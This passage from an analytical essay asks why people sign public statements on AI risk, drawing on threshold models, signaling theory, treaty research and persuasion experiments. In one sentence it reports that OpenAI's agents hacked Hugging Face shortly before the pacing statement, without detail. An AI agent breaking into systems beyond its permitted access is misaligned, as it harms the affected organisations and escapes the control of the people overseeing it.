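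Refusals of this kind can lose a statement more signatures than those of the people who refuse. The 15 people who want a strong text may also be the ones most willing to sign alone. If they reject a mild text, it loses its instigators, and the 85 who like the wording may all wait for somebody else to sign first.

### What a cheap signature fails to convey

An official who receives a list of names may want to know whether the signers know something about AI that she doesn't. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, assumes that useful information is scattered among citizens, who can pass it to a policymaker through petitions and protests. The policymaker can then use it or ignore it. How much she learns depends on which signers would have signed regardless of what they knew.

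*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models who takes part in political action that requires some sacrifice. Some extremists take part regardless of their own information, because they want to push a political leader towards a particular policy. Other extremists stay at home and hope that she decides without good information. Moderates who hardly care which policy she chooses don't think taking part is worth the trouble.

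Only the turnout of people Lohmann calls activist moderates reveals information. They have no fixed view of which policy is better, but they care enough to act when their information favors one. The leader discounts the extremists in the crowd and changes policy only if she estimates that enough activist moderates have turned out.

By this reasoning, an official should learn little from the signature of someone who has wanted to halt AI for years and would sign any text that moved in that direction. Dean Ball's signature on the pacing statement was more informative, because nine months earlier he had attacked the superintelligence statement. It would have been even more informative if he had not in the meantime joined OpenAI, which endorsed the pacing statement.

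Indifferent people stay away when signing has a personal downside. If it has none, they may sign too, and the official can no longer tell them from people who have seen something alarming. Suppose she thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being serious. If it is serious, 90% of experts would sign a statement with no personal downside, and 80% would sign even if it is not. For a statement that could harm their careers, the figures are 30% and 10%. These numbers are again illustrative.

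| What one expert does | Official's estimate that the danger is serious (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Signs the free statement | 90 / (90 + 80) = 53% |
| Signs the costly statement | 30 / (30 + 10) = 75% |
| Declines the free statement | 10 / (10 + 20) = 33% |
| Declines the costly statement | 70 / (70 + 90) = 44% |

One signature on the statement that is safe to sign barely moves her estimate from 50%. Refusals, by contrast, are more informative when signing is safe, because a person who declines then probably disagrees with the statement, while a person who declines to sign something risky may only be prudent. Meta's absence from the extinction statement could therefore be more revealing than the absence of most company heads from the pause letter, if the organisers asked Meta's leaders to sign.

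A larger ask does not always mean a greater risk for the signer. The actor Stephen Fry asked for far more by signing the superintelligence statement than Meta's employees did by signing the pacing statement, but an engineer at Meta who gave her name probably took the greater risk. An official deciding how much weight to give a signature has to consider the signer's position as well as the text.

Some governments run petition systems in which a set number of signatures, or quota, triggers a response. *Slacktivism* (Ginzburg 2019) models citizens who must make a small effort to sign and are unsure whether a petition can change anything. In a very large population, a higher quota leads more people to sign but leaves citizens worse off overall. If each person's information is poor enough, the result may also fail to reflect what they collectively know. The AI statements had no quota, so politicians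 could see the total before deciding whether it was impressive.

Lohmann objected to polls because the people who answer them have no incentive to be accurate, and their answers change with the wording and order of the questions. A named signature from an employee of an AI company is better evidence of conviction than a poll answer, but a poll can include the many people who would never sign anything.

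### The debate over depth and membership in treaties

Scholars of international relations have argued about a similar trade-off in treaties. They call a treaty deep if it makes governments do much that they would not otherwise have done. The question is whether a treaty must become shallower to attract more members.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that governments mostly comply with treaties, but argued that compliance is often high because governments write treaties that require little of them. The same may be true of the White House accord of September 2026, since the companies were already taking some of the steps they promised.

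In a later paper the three claimed that agreements which start with few members tend to become deeper than those which start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven countries, ranked from least to most by how much pollution each would allow. The members vote on one shared limit, and the middle member gets the limit it wants. If all eleven join, the middle member is the sixth country. If only the first five join, it is the third, which wants a much stricter limit.

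Gilligan replied that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to accept the same limit. Suppose two countries want a clean lake and a third does not much care. The first two have no reason to pollute more to bring in the third, because it wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing from theirs. A treaty with strict limits for the first two and a looser limit for the third could leave all three better off.

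He also worked out an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two. Every country would like the others to emit nothing, and one of the four proposes a treaty. The table gives his rounded results for a treaty without the fifth country and for one with it.

| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty among four | Treaty among five |
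|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of three other clean countries | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The fifth country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five together | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Adding the reluctant country makes the treaty deeper for the three others. They benefit from the reluctant country's cut, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts in return, while polluting slightly more itself.

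The fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the other countries' cuts without making any. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty fails if any invited country refuses. He admits that this is a limitation, since real treaties can come into force without every relevant country. The limitation is serious for AI, because a company or country that stayed out of a slowdown could gain a lead as well as avoid the burden of slowing down.

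Two historical cases give Gilligan some support. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer let countries emit different amounts, and it took effect with members accounting for 82% of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted. European monetary union, by contrast, needed a single money supply for everyone, and governments did discuss letting a committed core go ahead while others waited.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the supposed dilemma is too simple because agreements can be deep in several respects. AI statements vary in the same way. The superintelligence statement, for example, made a drastic demand but left open who should carry it out.

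*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes what an agreement requires its members to do from how much it increases cooperation. It estimates that increase from how much membership raises trade between countries. An equivalent test of an AI statement would measure what its signers did differently afterwards, which is much harder to observe than trade.

Most public statements resemble monetary union in that everyone signs the same words. But those words can impose very different duties on different people. The burden of the pause letter fell most heavily on the company heads, who were least willing to accept it. Gilligan's treaty puts a lighter burden on the reluctant country, which must cut its pollution by a third, while three of the willing countries must cut theirs by 89%.

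A statement that followed Gilligan's principle might ask company heads to promise outside testing, researchers to offer their time as testers, and everyone else to support the general aim. None of the main AI statements did this. The pacing statement came closest by letting people choose whether to give their names and add comments, but it made the same request of everyone.

Giving signatories different duties would also make a text longer and harder to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes the same problem in treaties. Offering every country the same agreement is wasteful because some can comply much more easily than others, but writing a separate agreement for each multiplies the work of making them. Petition organisers can struggle to get agreement on one sentence, so they would soon run into this problem.

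### Where the model fits the cases badly

The worked example of thresholds started with no signatories, but the organisers of the AI statements recruited some in advance. The Center for AI Safety had signed up Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others before it published its list.

To add early recruitment to the model, suppose organisers persuade a share s of the group in advance, regardless of those people's thresholds. The rule then becomes r(t+1) = s + (1 − s)F(r(t)). The larger ask stalled at 3.3% when nobody had signed beforehand. If organisers recruit 4% of the group first, participation still stalls, at about 11%. If they recruit 6%, almost everyone eventually signs. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that a few weeks of private persuasion could raise support for a demanding text as much as softening it would. Conditional promises to sign could have a similar effect,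 because 31% of this group would sign if 30% did.

When one statement attracts more eminent people than another, the reason may be that it asks for less, or that its organisers had better contacts.

The basic model also counts every person equally. Granovetter relaxed this by giving friends more weight than strangers. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a man with a threshold of 50% is watching. Twenty of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of those friends are rioting. If each friend counts double, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Machine learning researchers may have given Hinton's name far more than double weight.

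Some signatures may discourage other people from signing. Elon Musk's brought the pause letter publicity, but it could have put off anyone who suspected he wanted time to catch up. Granovetter's model cannot easily handle this, because it assumes that more participation never turns a willing person into an unwilling one. He gives the example of a restaurant where this assumption fails, because diners may avoid it both when it is almost empty and when it is too crowded.

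People who act at the same time may not be influencing one another. Granovetter discusses the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face shortly before the pacing statement appeared, and many employees may have signed because of the attack rather than because their colleagues had. A burst of signatures after a launch is equally hard to interpret, since both imitation and heavy press coverage would produce one.

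As Granovetter acknowledged, the model is also of little use when most thresholds are close to 0% or 100%. Some company heads might have refused to sign the pause letter however many professors signed it, because they would have accepted a pause only if their rivals committed to one. For them, the share that mattered was that of competing companies that had agreed, which stayed at or near zero.

For an open petition, it is unclear which group the share of signers should be measured against. The pacing statement is a better case because only employees of AI companies could sign. About 4% of the staff in Andrew Trask's estimates had signed by the first evening, and the number of signers grew by only about 17% over the next five days. This closely resembles the larger ask in the table, which stalls at a low level, but the same pattern would appear if nearly all the other employees disagreed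 with the text or if most of them had never been asked.

Researchers can sometimes estimate thresholds afterwards from the order in which people acted. Granovetter cites David Dozier's study of family planning in 23 Korean villages, which used 18 of the villages to predict what happened in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary methods when the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in their thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Granovetter advised caution because researchers could not have measured some of those characteristics in advance.

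The organisers of an online petition could try something similar if they recorded the time of each signature. The method would work only for signatories who could see the list when they signed, which excludes most of the famous ones.

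## Whether signing one statement makes the next step more or less likely

In the threshold model, each statement is a separate event, but the AI statements came one after another and often went to the same people. Dan Hendrycks defended the extinction statement partly as a first step, after which people who had acknowledged the danger could think about what to do. But signers might also feel that they have done their part. Psychologists have run experiments on both possibilities, mostly with much lower stakes.

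### A small request first

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the best-known of these experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives and asked them to let several men into their homes to list and classify every household product. About 22% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days before.

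The earlier call might simply have made the organisation more familiar, so Freedman and Fraser added two groups to check. In one, women agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked them, and 33% later accepted the visit. In the other, the caller only described his organisation, and 28% accepted. Neither figure was significantly higher than the 22% among women who got no earlier call, so a friendly conversation does not seem to have been enough to raise acceptance.

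In a second experiment, researchers asked homeowners to put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of them to do something small.

| Small request two weeks earlier | People asked | Agreed to the billboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 16.7% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
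| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |

The petition groups are the most relevant to AI statements. In those groups, 20 of 42 people agreed to the billboard, compared with 4 of the 24 who had received no earlier request. Even a petition on a different subject seemed to make people more likely to agree. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who freely agree to a small request come to see themselves as the kind of person who "takes action on things he believes in".

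Later results were much weaker. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the existing experiments and found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, which explains about 3% of the variation in who agrees. The technique worked only for causes that benefit others, and its success depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. The delay between the two requests made no difference, which is mildly encouraging for organisers whose next statement may be months away.

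Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2019), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated Freedman and Fraser's original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that nobody has reproduced an effect as large as the original.

### When a token gesture is enough

In *The Nature of Slacktivism*, Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) tested whether a small show of support can make people less likely to help further. "Slacktivism" is a mocking name for support that takes almost no effort and achieves almost nothing. They gave some people a pin in an envelope and asked others to wear one publicly. When a different experimenter later asked for a donation, the people who had shown their support publicly gave less than those who had shown it privately. The suggested explanation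 is that a public gesture has already made a good impression, so people feel less need to do more.

Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) point out in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* that comparing public supporters with private ones does not show whether a public gesture reduces later help. That requires a comparison with people who made no gesture, and two of the 2014 studies found no significant difference between them and public supporters. An organiser who collects public signatures for an open letter may therefore gain no extra help later, but there is little evidence that she loses help she would otherwise have had.

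Moussaoui and colleagues thought the effect might depend on why people make the gesture. They had students at a Swiss university imagine either helping an old person or trying to impress a job interviewer. They then offered some of the students a badge supporting blood donation, and asked everyone to volunteer for a few hours on a campaign. Among the 184 students whose answers they used, the badge made the odds of volunteering about four times as high for those who had imagined helping, but made no clear difference for those who had imagined the interview. About two thirds of the students who accepted a badge never wore it.

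Their two other experiments did not replicate this result. In the last one, students who had imagined trying to impress someone and then written a slogan reported giving blood less often than similar students who had written nothing. When the researchers combined all three experiments, the gesture seemed to help slightly when people were thinking about others and to hurt slightly when they were thinking about their image, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

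### Householders, researchers and executives

Some AI researchers are in a similar position to the householders. A professor who has signed one statement can decide by herself to sign another, give a talk or change her research topic. If she hesitated the first time because colleagues might laugh, the second time should be easier, since they already know her opinion.

Some people signed both the extinction statement and the pacing statement, but this does not show that the first signature led to the second, because people who feared AI in 2023 were more likely to sign in 2026 anyway. Freedman and Fraser avoided this problem by choosing who would receive the small request, which no organiser of an AI statement has done. Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement but resolved to stop signing group statements after he saw how newspapers had reported it.

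The anonymous and named signers of the pacing statement resemble the private and public supporters in the pin experiment. By that comparison, the anonymous signers should have done more per person afterwards than the named ones. But signers chose whether to give their names, and those who didn't may be more timid or have stricter employers. Only the organisers could find out what the anonymous signers did next.

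The experiments are a much poorer guide to how executives behave. A homeowner could accept a billboard without consulting anyone, but a company head asked to stop training a model has to consider investors, staff and rivals, whatever he signed last year. He can also easily attribute his signature to an outside reason. If Sam Altman believed he had signed the extinction statement because it was good publicity, or because Demis Hassabis had signed it, signing need not have changed how he saw himself.

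A signature can also put pressure on an executive because other people can quote it. Within weeks of the pacing statement, Bernie Sanders used the names on it against three company heads, though he did not get the pause he wanted. A Californian homeowner who had signed a petition would not have been reminded of it in the newspapers.

### A large request first

In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tried the reverse order. They asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who had heard only the smaller request.

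Cialdini thought that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that researchers repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne 45 years later and found almost exactly the same pattern.

The door-in-the-face technique, in which refusing a large request makes a person more likely to accept a smaller one, does not fit the events of spring 2023 well. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign the pause letter and then signed the Center for AI Safety's much milder statement. But the two requests were ten weeks apart, and Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only when the second request follows quickly. The smaller request also has to come from whoever made the larger one. The Center had never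 demanded a pause, and the Future of Life Institute, which had, helped the Center find signers without withdrawing its own demand.

Even if the pause letter did make the extinction statement easier to sign, it may not have made people more likely to act on it. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a review of 35 years of research, found that a large first request made people slightly more likely to agree to a smaller one, with a correlation of 0.126 across 78 tests. The correlation with carrying out the smaller request was 0.052 across 39 tests, which was not significant. Signing a statement of priorities is much closer to agreeing to a request than to carrying one out.

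### Did the pause letter hurt the statement that followed it?

In October 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the pause letter, which made the larger ask, had weakened the effect of the extinction statement. He had thought the letter deeply flawed and had not signed it, and he considered the statement the better text. He also complained that the letter had become a "club" for attacking anyone who worried about advanced AI, whether or not they had wanted a pause.

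There is little evidence for Mowshowitz's first point. The company heads who had not signed the letter did sign the extinction statement, and Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in full within five months. The statement might have had even more influence if nobody had asked for a pause, but Mowshowitz gives no example of someone who dismissed it because of the letter.

His second point is more convincing, partly because he has been arguing with these opponents for years. Later events also fit it. A White House adviser called the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter, and many readers took the pacing statement for a demand to slow down at once. They might have made the same mistake without the pause letter, since a text about slowing AI is easy to misread. Still, organisers seem to have become wary of the word "pause", and the main requests in the later texts are for a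 "prohibition", the means to "pace" development and a "slowdown".

### The radical flank

Other people expect a bold demand to help a modest one by making it look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, where the "flank" is the more extreme part of a movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

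Participants read about two groups from the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, but everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and public classes, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the second group on a 100-point scale.

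| What the first group demanded | First group was peaceful | First group was destructive |
|---|---|---|
| A phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| An end to fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Another group's destructive tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points, because they made the moderate group's methods seem less radical. A more extreme demand had no significant effect on that support. The animal rights experiment had a similar result, although an extreme demand did lead people to identify slightly more with the moderates. The extreme demand also reduced support for the group that made it. On a seven-point scale, that group's average support was 4.46 when it wanted better treatment of farm animals and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals altogether.

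The finding therefore gives little support to people who defend bold AI statements as a radical flank. The pause letter and the extinction statement asked for different things, but their organisers used the same peaceful method of publishing a text and collecting names. Based on these results, the letter should have done little to make the later statement look moderate.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also encouraged participants to contrast the two groups by describing one straight after the other. They expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates are one group. Mowshowitz describes opponents doing this with the pause letter.

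Moderates can push back by making clear how they differ from radicals. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, *They're going too far* found that moderate climate activists won more public support when they openly distanced themselves from radical ones. Mowshowitz did much the same when he insisted that the superintelligence statement was not a call for a pause. This tactic hurts the radicals, because their own side disowns them.

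### The complaint from campaigners for a halt

Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, made that complaint later in 2023 in a blog post with a co-author named Gabe. They mainly criticised responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises specific safeguards as its models reach certain levels of ability. They wrote that Amodei had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also objected to ARC, a non-profit that promoted such policies, calling them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

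Leahy and Gabe said this had made their own work harder. When they argued for a halt, people told them they were a minority even among those worried about AI, and that there was evidently an acceptable way to keep building bigger models. They believed that many supporters of scaling policies privately wanted a halt too but kept quiet to seem reasonable, which they called lying.

Several readers objected to that word. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, so long as she does not hide her preference. Another asked whether most people at the organisations believed in a halt at all, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would treat real disagreement as dishonesty. A third defended the two as a useful radical flank, though he thought their position was the moderate one given the danger.

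Their complaint could hold even if everyone were sincere. The forum post *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* illustrates this with explorers in a collapsing cave. Some want to go deeper and others want to leave. A third group then proposes continuing with helmets on. This makes leaving, which had been one of two options, look like the extreme one. When a large rock falls, the group puts on helmets and carries on.

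The story is an illustration and contains no data. The closest experimental evidence comes from *The Radical Flank*, whose participants read newspaper articles about a protest movement that was entirely peaceful, entirely violent or mixed. In one of its two experiments, on a campaign in Britain over university catering, the mixed version raised support for the moderates. In the other, on American protests against fracking, it lowered support for the radicals. This suggests that a contrast between two groups can help the moderate group or hurt the radical one. But the radicals in these experiments were violent, while Leahy and Gabe only held a strong opinion about policy.

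### The order of the statements and the events around them

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, a small ask, in 2023 and supported slower development in September 2026, which looks like a small commitment leading to a larger one. But none of them signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, more than two years after their first signature. They moved much further in the few months after Anthropic called for a way to pause and Hugging Face was hacked. A small first step was evidently not necessary, since Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord though neither was among the extinction statement's original signatories.

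Altman did not need the pause letter to prepare him to sign the extinction statement either. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post recalls the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, at which a senator quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The senator then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that this was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction. He had believed in the danger all along, and the obvious difference is that hundreds of other people also signed the statement.

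The public showed little sign of taking a second step after either 2023 text. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both launches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers were arguing for a campaign about everyday harms, and two search phrases are a narrow measure of interest. Still, their findings are evidence against the hope that one famous sentence would start a public movement by itself.

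The complaint that moderate proposals crowd out calls for a halt has also held up poorly as a long-run prediction. If scaling policies pushed the idea of a halt out of respectable debate in 2023, the effect had worn off by September 2026, when Amodei himself was urging companies to slow down. It may still have delayed campaigners by three years. Nobody can tell how politicians would have treated a moratorium in 2023 if the companies had offered no alternative.

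The simplest explanation for most of this sequence is that AI became more capable and more alarming, and people then accepted larger asks. Mowshowitz's point about the pause letter as a label also has some support, mainly from how readers misunderstood later texts. The label cannot have been decisive, since more than a thousand employees still signed a request about slowing AI. Organisers also adjusted each new text to the opinions of the time, so the order of the statements was partly a result of changes in opinion that it might seem to have caused.

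An organiser could separate the two with an experiment. Suppose she has the addresses of 4,000 researchers. She sends a mild statement to a random half, and a month later sends everyone a more demanding one. If about a fifth of them sign the second statement, a gap of four percentage points between the two halves' signing rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This method would not work for the heads of frontier AI companies, because there are too few of them to divide into groups.
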